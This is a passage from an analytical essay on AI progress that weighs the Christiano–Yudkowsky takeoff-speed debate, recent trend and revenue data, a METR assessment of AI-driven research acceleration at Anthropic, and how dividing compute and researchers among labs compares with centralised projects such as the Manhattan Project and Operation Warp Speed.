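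Tracking only the leading lab is a reasonable way to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, as long as the runner-up is about two months behind. Pooling all labs' research is better for estimating the effect of a large change in the total, but it counts money spent on yet another language model the same as money spent on a world model. Tadepalli similarly objects that if research were simply the sum of people's efforts, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It is still right to count labs as separate chances when their approaches could fail for different reasons.

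The methods can also be combined. Suppose language models have an 80% chance of leading to transformative AI, and five labs would need ten years to get there at a constant level of research. Five more labs of the same kind would shorten the wait to 7.1 years at λ = 0.5, but leave the chance at 80%. A single lab with an independent approach and a 10% chance of success would raise the overall chance to 82%, but would barely change the date if language models did work.

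## Whether a crowded field advances smoothly

Forecasters extrapolate from past progress whether they pool all research or follow only the leading lab. Extrapolation works best when progress is steady, and having many competitors may be a reason to expect steady progress. If many well-funded groups want the same thing, one of them should make each easy improvement soon after it becomes possible, leaving only small improvements for later. Having dozens of labs would then make transformative AI easier to forecast as well as more likely.

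The economist Robin Hanson defended an early form of this view in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the industrial one. Many people would invent and improve technologies over decades, each making others possible, as steam engines made railways possible. No single invention would change everything. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations of human brains. That now looks unlikely, but innovation could still come in many small pieces without them.

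### Christiano's argument for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, gave the best-known modern version in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth of 19% a year, nearly seven times the present rate, at which output doubles in about 25 years.

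The reasoning has four main steps:

1. If a goal is obviously valuable, many people will work towards it, often by different routes.
2. A slightly worse version is easier to build, so somebody will build it first.
3. The slightly worse version is almost as useful, so it attracts money and researchers.
4. Those researchers make the easy improvements, so the full version is only a small advance when it arrives.

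Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the essay in a published online chat. Christiano accepted that a single project can improve suddenly, for example when its researchers learn a training trick they had been missing, but said this rarely happens at the leading projects, which "have picked the low hanging fruit". A new method also tends to start out worse than the one it eventually replaces. In a large field, people notice it and invest in it before it catches up, so a forecaster can see its performance approaching that of the older method.

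Steady progress can still be very fast. Christiano expected AI to double the speed of AI research, then double it again in less time. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total stays under 24 months no matter how many doublings there are. Real bottlenecks would interrupt this sequence, but anyone who extended a straight line from its first few months would badly underestimate what followed. Christiano also gave about a one-in-three chance that takeoff would be fast rather than gradual.

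In a later conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that transformative AI will come from mainstream research, an assumption the argument needs. Christiano expected the work leading to it to be much more crowded than language modelling was in 2021. A major AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded area would seriously challenge this view.

### Yudkowsky's case for sudden leaps

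Yudkowsky thinks the third step is plainly invalid, because a technology with 95% of the necessary ideas may have almost none of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slower aeroplanes.

Yudkowsky compares AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces an average of *k* neutrons in the next generation, the number after *n* generations is proportional to *k*ⁿ. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with *k* = 0.999 has almost died out, while one with *k* = 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold. A tiny improvement in design can therefore make an enormous difference.

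How suddenly this happens depends on the length of a generation. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second. If each generation of AI took three months to train, then with a *k* of 1.001 its abilities would take 173 years to double, and people would have plenty of time to notice. For a sudden takeoff, AI would need to improve itself much more at each step, or use a much faster method than training a new model.

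Yudkowsky also doubts the first step, because people can compete only for gains they recognise. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a *secret*, something people could find out but that few yet know or believe. The industry might spend heavily on AI while neglecting the most important route, so that one group could invest $1 billion in it before anyone else had invested $100 million. In Yudkowsky's reading of history, many advances came from places where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". This objection is strong, because rivals tend to crowd into approaches that already look promising, which can leave others neglected even in a crowded field.

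The two also disagree about what human evolution implies for AI. Human and chimpanzee brains are similar in many ways, but only humans build nuclear power stations, so Yudkowsky infers that a small change in design can bring a huge gain in ability. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it could leave easy improvements unused for millions of years. AI companies have strong reasons to look for such improvements. This answers the analogy fairly well if the companies know where to look.

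### Why many small gains make a smooth trend

The statistical part of the dispute concerns the number and size of discoveries. Suppose discoveries arrive independently at random, at an average rate of *m* a year, and each adds *g* points to some measure of ability. Average progress is *mg* points a year, with a standard deviation of *g*√*m*. The standard deviation as a fraction of average progress is therefore

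$$\frac{g\sqrt{m}}{mg}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Average progress is 10 points a year in every row of the table, but progress is ten times as steady when there are a hundred times as many discoveries.

| Discoveries a year | Points from each | Standard deviation | Chance of 5 points or fewer in a year | Chance of 20 points or more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | less than one in a million | less than one in a million |
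| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 7% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 37% | 26% |

Many small discoveries do not make progress smooth if there are also a few large ones. Suppose half of the progress comes from 100 discoveries a year worth 0.05 points each, and the other half from an average of one discovery a year worth 5 points. About 99% of discoveries are then small, but the standard deviation of annual progress is still about 5 points. The very unequal profits from innovation that Scherer described suggest such a mixture is realistic, although profit is only a rough guide to technical progress.

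The gains must also be mostly independent. If 100 independent gains each have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, their total has a standard deviation of 1 point. That rises to 3.3 points if the correlation between any two gains is only 0.1. A better AI research assistant could cause such a correlation by speeding up many projects at once.

One lab's progress is usually less steady than the industry's because the lab makes fewer discoveries. If an industry averages 100 equally important discoveries a year and one lab averages ten of them, the industry's yearly progress typically varies by about 10% and the lab's by about 32%, assuming the lab learns nothing from its rivals.

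### Go programs, start-ups and the limits of a field

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is one of Yudkowsky's main examples of a leap. Go programs had improved by about one stone, or unit of handicap, a year from 1980 to 2015. In a discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra about the size of the leap, Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was about five years ahead of the nearest competition. He then recalculated using Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounted to 16 years of progress in about five. Christiano finally estimated that AlphaZero was probably ten years ahead of schedule, and conceded that this was a lot more than five.

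AlphaGo was a real jump, but few people had been working on the problem. Christiano attributes the jump to a shift from individuals writing programs to a large lab building one. Yudkowsky points out that companies were already spending billions on better software, yet no other medium-sized team with similar computing power was trying to build anything like AlphaGo. They largely agree that the leap was possible because so little had been invested in the problem, but disagree about whether the last steps to transformative AI will be equally neglected. In 2026, a leap of this size seems less likely in language models, which attract most of the industry's money, than in an approach that only a few neolabs are trying.

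Start-ups are a less useful test, because a start-up can beat a large firm without a leap in technology. Customers may all move to a product that is only slightly better. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument from Amazon, in which he asks where the earlier company was that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's value. Christiano accepts that some start-ups make sudden technical progress but thinks they account for a very small share of the total, though neither side offered a count. The history of American jet fighters is more favourable to Yudkowsky, since marginal firms produced the most dramatic breakthroughs. Even if such breakthroughs are a small share of all progress, they could include the one that matters most.

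Christiano considers the atomic bomb the closest thing to a real exception, but developing it still took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. The first aeroplane, by contrast, had to improve a lot before it mattered, and by then aviation was becoming an industry.

The results of all these tests depend on how one defines a field. After any leap, a believer in gradual progress can say the field was too small to be crowded, and a critic can reply that it was part of a larger, crowded field. This happened in 2021 with EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. An outside estimate suggested that the earlier program MuZero would have needed four times as much play. Yudkowsky thought a jump of this size, if real, contradicted Christiano's view. Christiano replied that few people had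 been working on learning the games from so little play, and guessed that progress in the previous two years had been twofold and fourfold.

A fairer test defines the field by the task, such as translating text or making money, rather than by the technique. If a method that hardly anybody was working on suddenly beats the best existing one at a valuable task, that still counts against Christiano's claim. Christiano accepts this standard and would also consider how many people were working on the task and how fast they were already improving. This makes the claim testable, but only over many cases, because the claim is only that leaps become rarer as more people and money enter a field.

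### Trend lines since 2024

Recent evidence can test only part of the dispute, because Yudkowsky and Christiano would both forecast the near future mostly by extending existing trends. They disagree most about what will happen shortly before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. The four-year doubling of world output also has not happened yet.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress with a single straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit those three best overall. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also fit each measure well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

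One innovation therefore seems to have changed the trend for the whole industry, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than many small gains would. But rivals had reasoning models within months, and progress on the new trend was again fairly steady. That is closer to what Christiano expected. A forecaster who extended the old trend in mid-2024 would have been right about the direction of progress but seriously underestimated its speed.

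Non-reasoning models improved more smoothly. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the record for these models rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, in five steps of 0.6 to 2.7 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each held the record during that time. A crowded field should produce this pattern, although many of the scores are uncertain by several points. The series also looks smooth partly because it leaves out reasoning models, the most important innovation of the period.

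A trend can be steady but much steeper than expected. In 2021, Christiano suggested that the value of Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, might quickly reach less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Anthropic sells more than coding tools, so the comparison is loose, but annual doubling was evidently a poor guide to how fast an AI business could grow.

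### Hundreds of mathematical problems at once

Mathematics has departed more sharply from past trends. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) places the turning point in July 2025, when AI did better at the International Mathematical Olympiad than most mathematicians had expected. At the time, progress on a well-known list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős was much slower. Quanta reports that in the 20 months to August 2025, the list's editor changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved", or fewer than six a month. Some of the solutions were old ones that people had rediscovered.

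On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing maths problems out of about 4,000 it had attempted (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the results included 90 of the 500 leading open problems on one list. The solution rates for these two sets of problems are not directly comparable, but the solutions clearly came in a burst.

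A steady improvement in ability can produce a sudden burst of results. Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 problems follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and a model solves every problem below its level. If the model's level rises steadily from 75 to 80, 85 and 90, the number of problems it can solve rises from 25 to 91, 267 and 635. A lab that published its results at level 75 and then nothing until level 85 would appear to solve 242 new problems at once.

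Progress was extremely fast, but there had also been smaller advances before October. *The Month AI Conquered Math* describes how a 30-year-old conjecture and a 153-year-old one were settled in late July, followed on 1 August by ten results from an internal OpenAI model. In September OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

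According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it tried its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. That two rivals were so close is evidence against a single lab having an important secret. But the burst of results supports Yudkowsky's point that gradual progress in ability can have abrupt effects, especially when outsiders cannot see the models.

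### The speed-up inside Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

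METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered the figure very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Staff said in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

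If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. This is close to the milestone that Christiano expected before any explosive growth, though he was describing the whole field and METR studied one company. Anthropic's staff were still using AI mainly as an assistant, and AI's independent contributions were only beginning to matter. This gradual change supports Christiano's view. The acceleration is also much smaller than the leap in Go, since a lab working at twice its old pace for a year would end up one year ahead of its old trend rather than ten.

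But progress that starts gradually may not stay gradual. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, although it had little confidence in that finding. A further doubling in six months would fit Christiano's accelerating sequence, but it would give governments and rival labs little more warning than one of Yudkowsky's sudden leaps would.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz explains that the released models alone could support a story of a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. Mythos scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was back near the old trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Mythos may have used more training compute than Anthropic's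 usual trend, in which case the jump might be temporary. Adding the unreleased models made the jump look more like the start of a lasting acceleration.

### How an industry trend can hide a jump

Forecasters often track the industry's best score, but a lab can make a large advance without changing that score much. Suppose the leading lab is at 160 points and a rival jumps from 148 to 162. The rival has gained 14 points, about a year's progress at Anthropic's earlier pace, but the best score has risen by only 2. The average across ten equally weighted labs would also rise by only 1.4 points. If the rival keeps its model private, neither figure changes.

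The total can also grow at an accelerating rate when no individual lab does. Todd found that the combined revenue growth of leading AI companies looked fairly steady and exponential on a chart, although OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total.

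Data from individual labs would therefore test Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views better than an industry total, but competition makes such data hard to get. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of progress because most research happens inside the frontier labs, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, partly because that evidence might help others go faster. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

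METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether the company pulled ahead or its rivals sped up by a similar amount. One of the unreleased models behind the estimate had finished training in July, so anyone still judging Anthropic by its released models when METR published on 5 November was using information at least three months old.

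## Dividing chips and researchers among many projects

A lab that uses AI to speed up its research needs chips to run that AI, and it competes with other labs for them. The portfolio argument assumes that parallel efforts don't lower each other's chances of success. This assumption is reasonable for a new lab that brings in chips and researchers the field would not otherwise have had, but a lab that takes them from existing labs may lower those labs' chances by more than its own chance adds.

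### Splitting a fixed pool

Suppose 300 units of compute are available, and any project with 100 units has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others. The best way to divide the compute depends on how a project's chance of success changes with more or less than 100 units. The table shows the chance of at least one success.

| Returns to compute in each project | One project with 300 units | Three with 100 | Ten with 30 |
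|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing below 100 units, no extra gain above | 20% | 49% | 0% |
| Constant returns | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Diminishing returns from the first unit | 35% | 49% | 69% |

In the top row, trying an approach takes 100 units. A planner who controls the whole pool can run three trials, while ten labs with 30 units each cannot run any. With constant returns, each extra unit cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same percentage, so it doesn't matter how the units are divided. In the bottom row, a project's chance of success is proportional to the square root of its compute, and ten small labs do twice as well as one large lab. That advantage disappears if all ten use the same approach and it cannot work.

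Adding a fourth lab with 100 new units raises the chance from 49% to 59% in every row. In this example, adding a lab that brings new resources always helps, but dividing the same resources among more labs may not.

### New money and old chips

A new lab's funding can raise the price of chips without immediately increasing their supply. For example, three labs might each spend $100 on chips at $1 each, buying all 300 that exist. If a fourth lab also spends $100 before chipmakers can expand production, the price rises to $1.33 and each lab gets 75 chips. If a trial needs 100 chips, no lab can run one, and the chance of success falls from 49% to zero. Under the square-root rule, the chance instead rises to 53%, but it would have risen to 59% if there had been 100 more chips.

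Chip supply responds to spending, but it takes time. Meta alone expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public that November, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports. Money on this scale may eventually pay for additional chips, but its first effect is probably to help the buyer outbid other labs.

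Experienced researchers are also scarce, but moving some of them to a new lab can still help. Suppose a lab's percentage chance of success equals the square root of its number of researchers, so that a lab with 400 has a 20% chance. If 16 leave to try an independent approach, the old lab's chance drops to 19.6% and the new lab has a 4% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 22.8%. But if a lab needs at least 20 researchers to achieve anything, the new lab has no chance, and the move lowers the overall chance to 19.6%.

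AI is beginning to ease the shortage of researchers. According to an experimental Anthropic index cited by Exame, Claude led 26% of the AI research and development work that the company measured in August 2026. This makes the competition for chips more important, since labs can increasingly use compute to do work they once had to hire people for.

### What it costs to test an idea

In November 2025, Axios reported that training a frontier-sized model could soon cost nearly $1 billion. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress was the main source of recent growth in what models can do. According to a Chinese summary of the article, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer.

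The table converts such figures into time on Nvidia's H100 chip. It assumes that an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, achieves 40% of that in practice and costs $2 an hour to rent. The estimates in the first two rows come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025).

| Work | Operations | H100-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments in the original transformer paper | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 28 | $56 |
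| Typical new pretraining idea in 2028, if trends continue | 10²⁴ | 690,000 | $1.4 million |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $140 million |

At these rates, Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 hours. A lab with a hundredth as many would need eight months. Some neolabs could therefore train a model with that much compute, though perhaps not one as good as Claude. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although it cannot see their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

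Anthropic's strongest models may also have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that a statement about "most" models doesn't rule this out for Claude Mythos and Fable. The final training run also uses only part of the compute that developing a model takes. MiniMax did about 3,700 trial runs before training MiniMax-01, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. OpenAI attributes its rapid pretraining gains in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

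Some large gains don't require a better base model. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly the model does so. IT之家 reports from Kaplan's figures that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137. The later training that taught o1 to reason raised the score more than a better base model did, and a lab can test such training on a model it already has.

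Other abilities seem to require a minimum level of pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged below a loss of 0.8. When the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began to solve long-standing mathematical problems one after another. According to the Free Press Journal, Pachocki stressed that nobody could be sure beforehand at what loss this would happen. If ten labs had each run out of compute at a loss of about 0.91, the level GPT-4 reached, they might all have missed these abilities.

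### Whether small experiments can be trusted

Nelson's case for parallel projects requires early tests to be both cheap and informative. Small experiments with language models are easily cheap enough. If Barnett's trend continues, the experiments behind a typical idea in 2028 would use 1% of the compute used to train a 10²⁶-operation model. It is less clear whether such experiments are informative enough.

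Suppose a planner has 300 units, a full trial costs 100, and each idea has a 10% chance of being good. The planner can run three full trials at once, or spend 5 units on an early test of each of 20 ideas and then run full trials of the two that look best.

| Early tests | Chance of finding a good idea |
|---|---|
| None, three full trials | 27% |
| 20 tests that reveal nothing | 19% |
| 20 tests that are each right 80% of the time | 52% |
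| 20 tests that are always right | 88% |

Ten labs with 30 units each could test 60 ideas between them, but none would have enough for a full trial. The best arrangement might be for many small labs to run the early tests and for someone with far more money to back the most promising results. Investors sometimes play this role, as Nvidia did when it backed SSI after seeing its research.

Small experiments have produced useful ideas. Barnett examined 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half needed no more than eight H100 GPUs. These figures exclude failed experiments and much of the later work to confirm that an idea helps large models. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the compute required has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

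Much of the labour also goes into ideas that fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have made 82 improvements that cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about $2,500 of human work, most of it on failed ideas. At that rate, the 33-fold speed-up would have cost less than $900,000 in labour, though METR considers its estimate very uncertain.

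Tests on small models often, but not always, predict what will work better in larger ones. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text. About 80% of the time, results from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two collections would be better for a billion-parameter model. For some benchmarks, a more sensitive way of scoring answers gave similar accuracy with 0.01% of the larger model's compute. Other benchmarks were hard to predict at any size. A billion parameters is also very small by current standards, since Kimi K3 has 2,800 times as many.

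Better methods can make small tests more reliable. Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that training every small model with identical settings could make the wrong data look best. Across 23 data recipes, small models trained with lower learning rates, which means smaller adjustments at each step, gave results that agreed much better with those of carefully tuned large models.

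But some advantages shrink or reverse as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared ten optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The fastest sped up training 1.4-fold for models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1-fold for models with 1.2 billion. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), repeating a set of Wikipedia-derived text 36 times instead of 24 improved the performance of a model with 35 million parameters but worsened that of a model with 80 million. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that one team accurately predicted a 67-billion-parameter model's performance from models that used a thousandth of the compute. However, only larger runs can confirm such a prediction.

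The opposite mistake, rejecting an idea that would have worked at a larger scale, could do more harm. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design for processing text. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimate that even an early version of the transformer would have had an advantage of about 350-fold at 2023 levels of compute, though this is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. A small test would still have shown that the transformer was better, even if it understated by how much.

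Small experiments have also misled the industry. In 2020, Kaplan and others estimated how developers should divide compute between making models larger and training them on more data. Their rule recommended too little data, partly because they based it on small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the 2022 correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute.

An idea that helps only slightly at small scale would be easy to miss. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. A small lab might reasonably drop it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some ideas might make small models worse and large ones better. Nobody knows how common such ideas are, because a lab has little reason to scale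 up something that failed its first test.

All these studies concern changes to language models, so they cannot show how much it would cost to test a world model or a replacement for gradient descent. For language models, the evidence favours having many groups run small experiments, but not dividing all compute equally among them. Anthropic's plans fit this. According to UA.News, when Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, its chief executive expected continued small-scale research to make up some of the lost time, but by no means all.

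### The atomic bomb under one planner

The Manhattan Project had enough money to run several full trials and enough authority to combine their results. One of its main tasks was to enrich uranium, or raise the proportion of the isotope uranium-235. In 1944, while its gaseous-diffusion and electromagnetic plants were still under construction, it added a third plant that used thermal diffusion, a method the US Navy had been developing. The new plant cost about $16 million, compared with roughly $500 million for each of the other two.

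None of these methods could quickly produce enough bomb-grade uranium by itself, so in 1945 the project ran them in sequence. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to about 0.9%, gaseous diffusion raised it to about 23%, and electromagnetic separation raised it to about 89%. If three competing companies had each developed one method, each might have had a disappointing product, with no agreement to combine them.

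The project also pursued more than one bomb design. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of nuclear material into another, while an implosion bomb squeezes a core with explosives. The Los Alamos laboratory initially concentrated on guns for both uranium and plutonium. In 1944 it found that reactor-made plutonium gave off too many stray neutrons, which would start the chain reaction too early in a gun. Los Alamos dropped the plutonium gun that July and moved much of its staff to implosion, which a small group had been studying since 1943. It successfully tested an implosion bomb a year later, and the uranium gun also worked.

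Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020) quotes a paper by Lenfle and a co-author that attributes the project's success to a mix of parallel trials and trial and error. The paper contrasts this with the usual practice of planning a project in fixed phases. Two designs were useful because the laboratory could change how much it invested in each as it learned more. Competing companies can also change direction, but a company whose design is failing cannot order a rival to hire its engineers or share results.

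A planner can also abandon a good method. The centrifuge method that the project gave up in 1942 later became the standard way to enrich uranium. Stopping it was probably sensible during the war, when speed mattered most. But the method was developed later only because other researchers took it up again, which is a reason not to give one planner permanent control of a whole field.

### Operation Warp Speed

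The US government began Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up Covid-19 vaccine development. Its six best-known candidates covered three types of vaccine, with two companies or partnerships working on each type.

| Type | Candidate | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA | Pfizer and BioNTech | December 2020 |
| Messenger RNA | Moderna | December 2020 |
| Viral vector | Janssen | February 2021 |
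| Viral vector | AstraZeneca and Oxford | None, though many other countries used it |
| Protein | Novavax | July 2022 |
| Protein | Sanofi and GSK | None |

Choosing two vaccine candidates of each type protected the programme against the failure of either a company or a technology. Suppose each type has a 50% chance of working, and each company has a 60% chance of succeeding if its type works. Six companies using one type would have a 50% chance of producing at least one vaccine, while two companies on each of three independent types would have an 80% chance, even though each company's own chance is 30% in both cases.

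The government also paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines would work. This saved months, because companies could make large quantities before the final trial results. Doses of an unsuccessful vaccine would be worthless, but that loss was small compared with the losses from a longer pandemic. Pfizer paid for its own development, so the programme helped it mainly through an advance order for 100 million doses, worth $1.95 billion.

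An AI planner could similarly fund several approaches and let some fail without ruining the people who worked on them, though deciding when to stop funding one would be harder. Clinical trials could show within months whether a vaccine prevented illness, but no comparable trial can show that a world model will lead to transformative AI, or that a struggling approach will not.

### Several bets inside one company

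A large company can run its own portfolio of bets. *Parallel Bets, Microsoft, and AI Strategies*, a 2023 essay on MatthewBall.co, describes how Microsoft prepared for changes in personal computing in the 1980s. It kept improving its MS-DOS operating system while working on Windows, a version of Unix, and OS/2, which it developed with IBM. It also wrote applications that could run on other companies' systems, and later bought 20% of a company that sold Unix systems. When Windows 3.0 succeeded in 1990, Microsoft shifted its effort towards Windows.

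Microsoft's later failure in mobile phones shows that the projects in such a portfolio can still share a weakness. The company assumed that smartphones should be cheap, have keyboards and appeal mainly to business users. It also assumed that it could license its software to phone makers, as it had to PC makers. The iPhone did well with a different design, and Google gave Android away. More projects based on Microsoft's assumptions would have provided little protection.

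Microsoft funded both its own AI researchers and an outside lab, OpenAI. At the end of 2022, it employed more than 1,500 AI researchers and had invested about $3 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI's team of about 250 had built models that overtook those of Microsoft's own research division. Microsoft then committed another $10 billion to OpenAI while continuing to develop its own models. The outside investment succeeded, but according to the essay, parallel projects can leave each team short of money and demoralise staff who find their employer funding a competitor. It is hard to know whether Microsoft's researchers would have done better with all the money, since few people expected transformers to improve so fast.

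Google had two major AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them in 2023 in the hope of making faster progress. The combined Google DeepMind still works on more than language models. For example, its Genie models generate interactive worlds, and its researchers have experimented with text diffusion. Counting Google as one project therefore misses some of the variety in its research.

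Projects inside one company can share chips, code and the results of failed experiments, which would reduce the waste caused by secrecy between rivals. But they depend on the same budget and the same executives' priorities, as Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI showed. A company that earns most of its money from language models may keep researching an alternative but never give it enough compute for a full trial.

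### Would one Western project be faster?

Some proposals would go further by combining the leading Western labs into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers it very unclear whether this would be good overall and leans against it, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought expects pooled compute to help a single project move faster, but expects more bureaucracy and possibly less innovation to slow it down.

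Pooling chips would bring a substantial but temporary benefit. The five American labs in Epoch AI's estimates had the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 3.5 times as many as OpenAI had. OpenAI's own capacity had been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, a merger would have given one project the compute that OpenAI could otherwise have expected about 13 months later, assuming all the chips were equally usable and none had to keep serving customers.

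If 13 months of growth in compute brought 13 months of progress, the merged project would start about 1.1 years ahead. If bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas then made its progress 20% slower, it would fall behind the separate labs after about five and a half years. If compute accounted for only half of progress, the head start would last less than three years. A central project therefore looks better if transformative AI is very close than if it still needs several new ideas.

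Economies of scale don't necessarily require a single project. Forethought points out that if the revenue from advanced AI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the market and still cover their training costs. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was projecting annual revenue of $9 billion, according to Axios. That is many times the cost of training a frontier model, which suggests that training costs alone had not yet made a monopoly inevitable. It doesn't prove that AI companies are profitable, because they also pay for experiments, staff and serving customers.

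Antitrust law would also make a merger difficult. Competition might produce enough extra innovation to justify some duplicated spending, although Forethought doesn't estimate how much. The effect of a merger would depend on whether the central project pursued several approaches, as the Manhattan Project did, or used its larger pool of chips and researchers to train one bigger language model.

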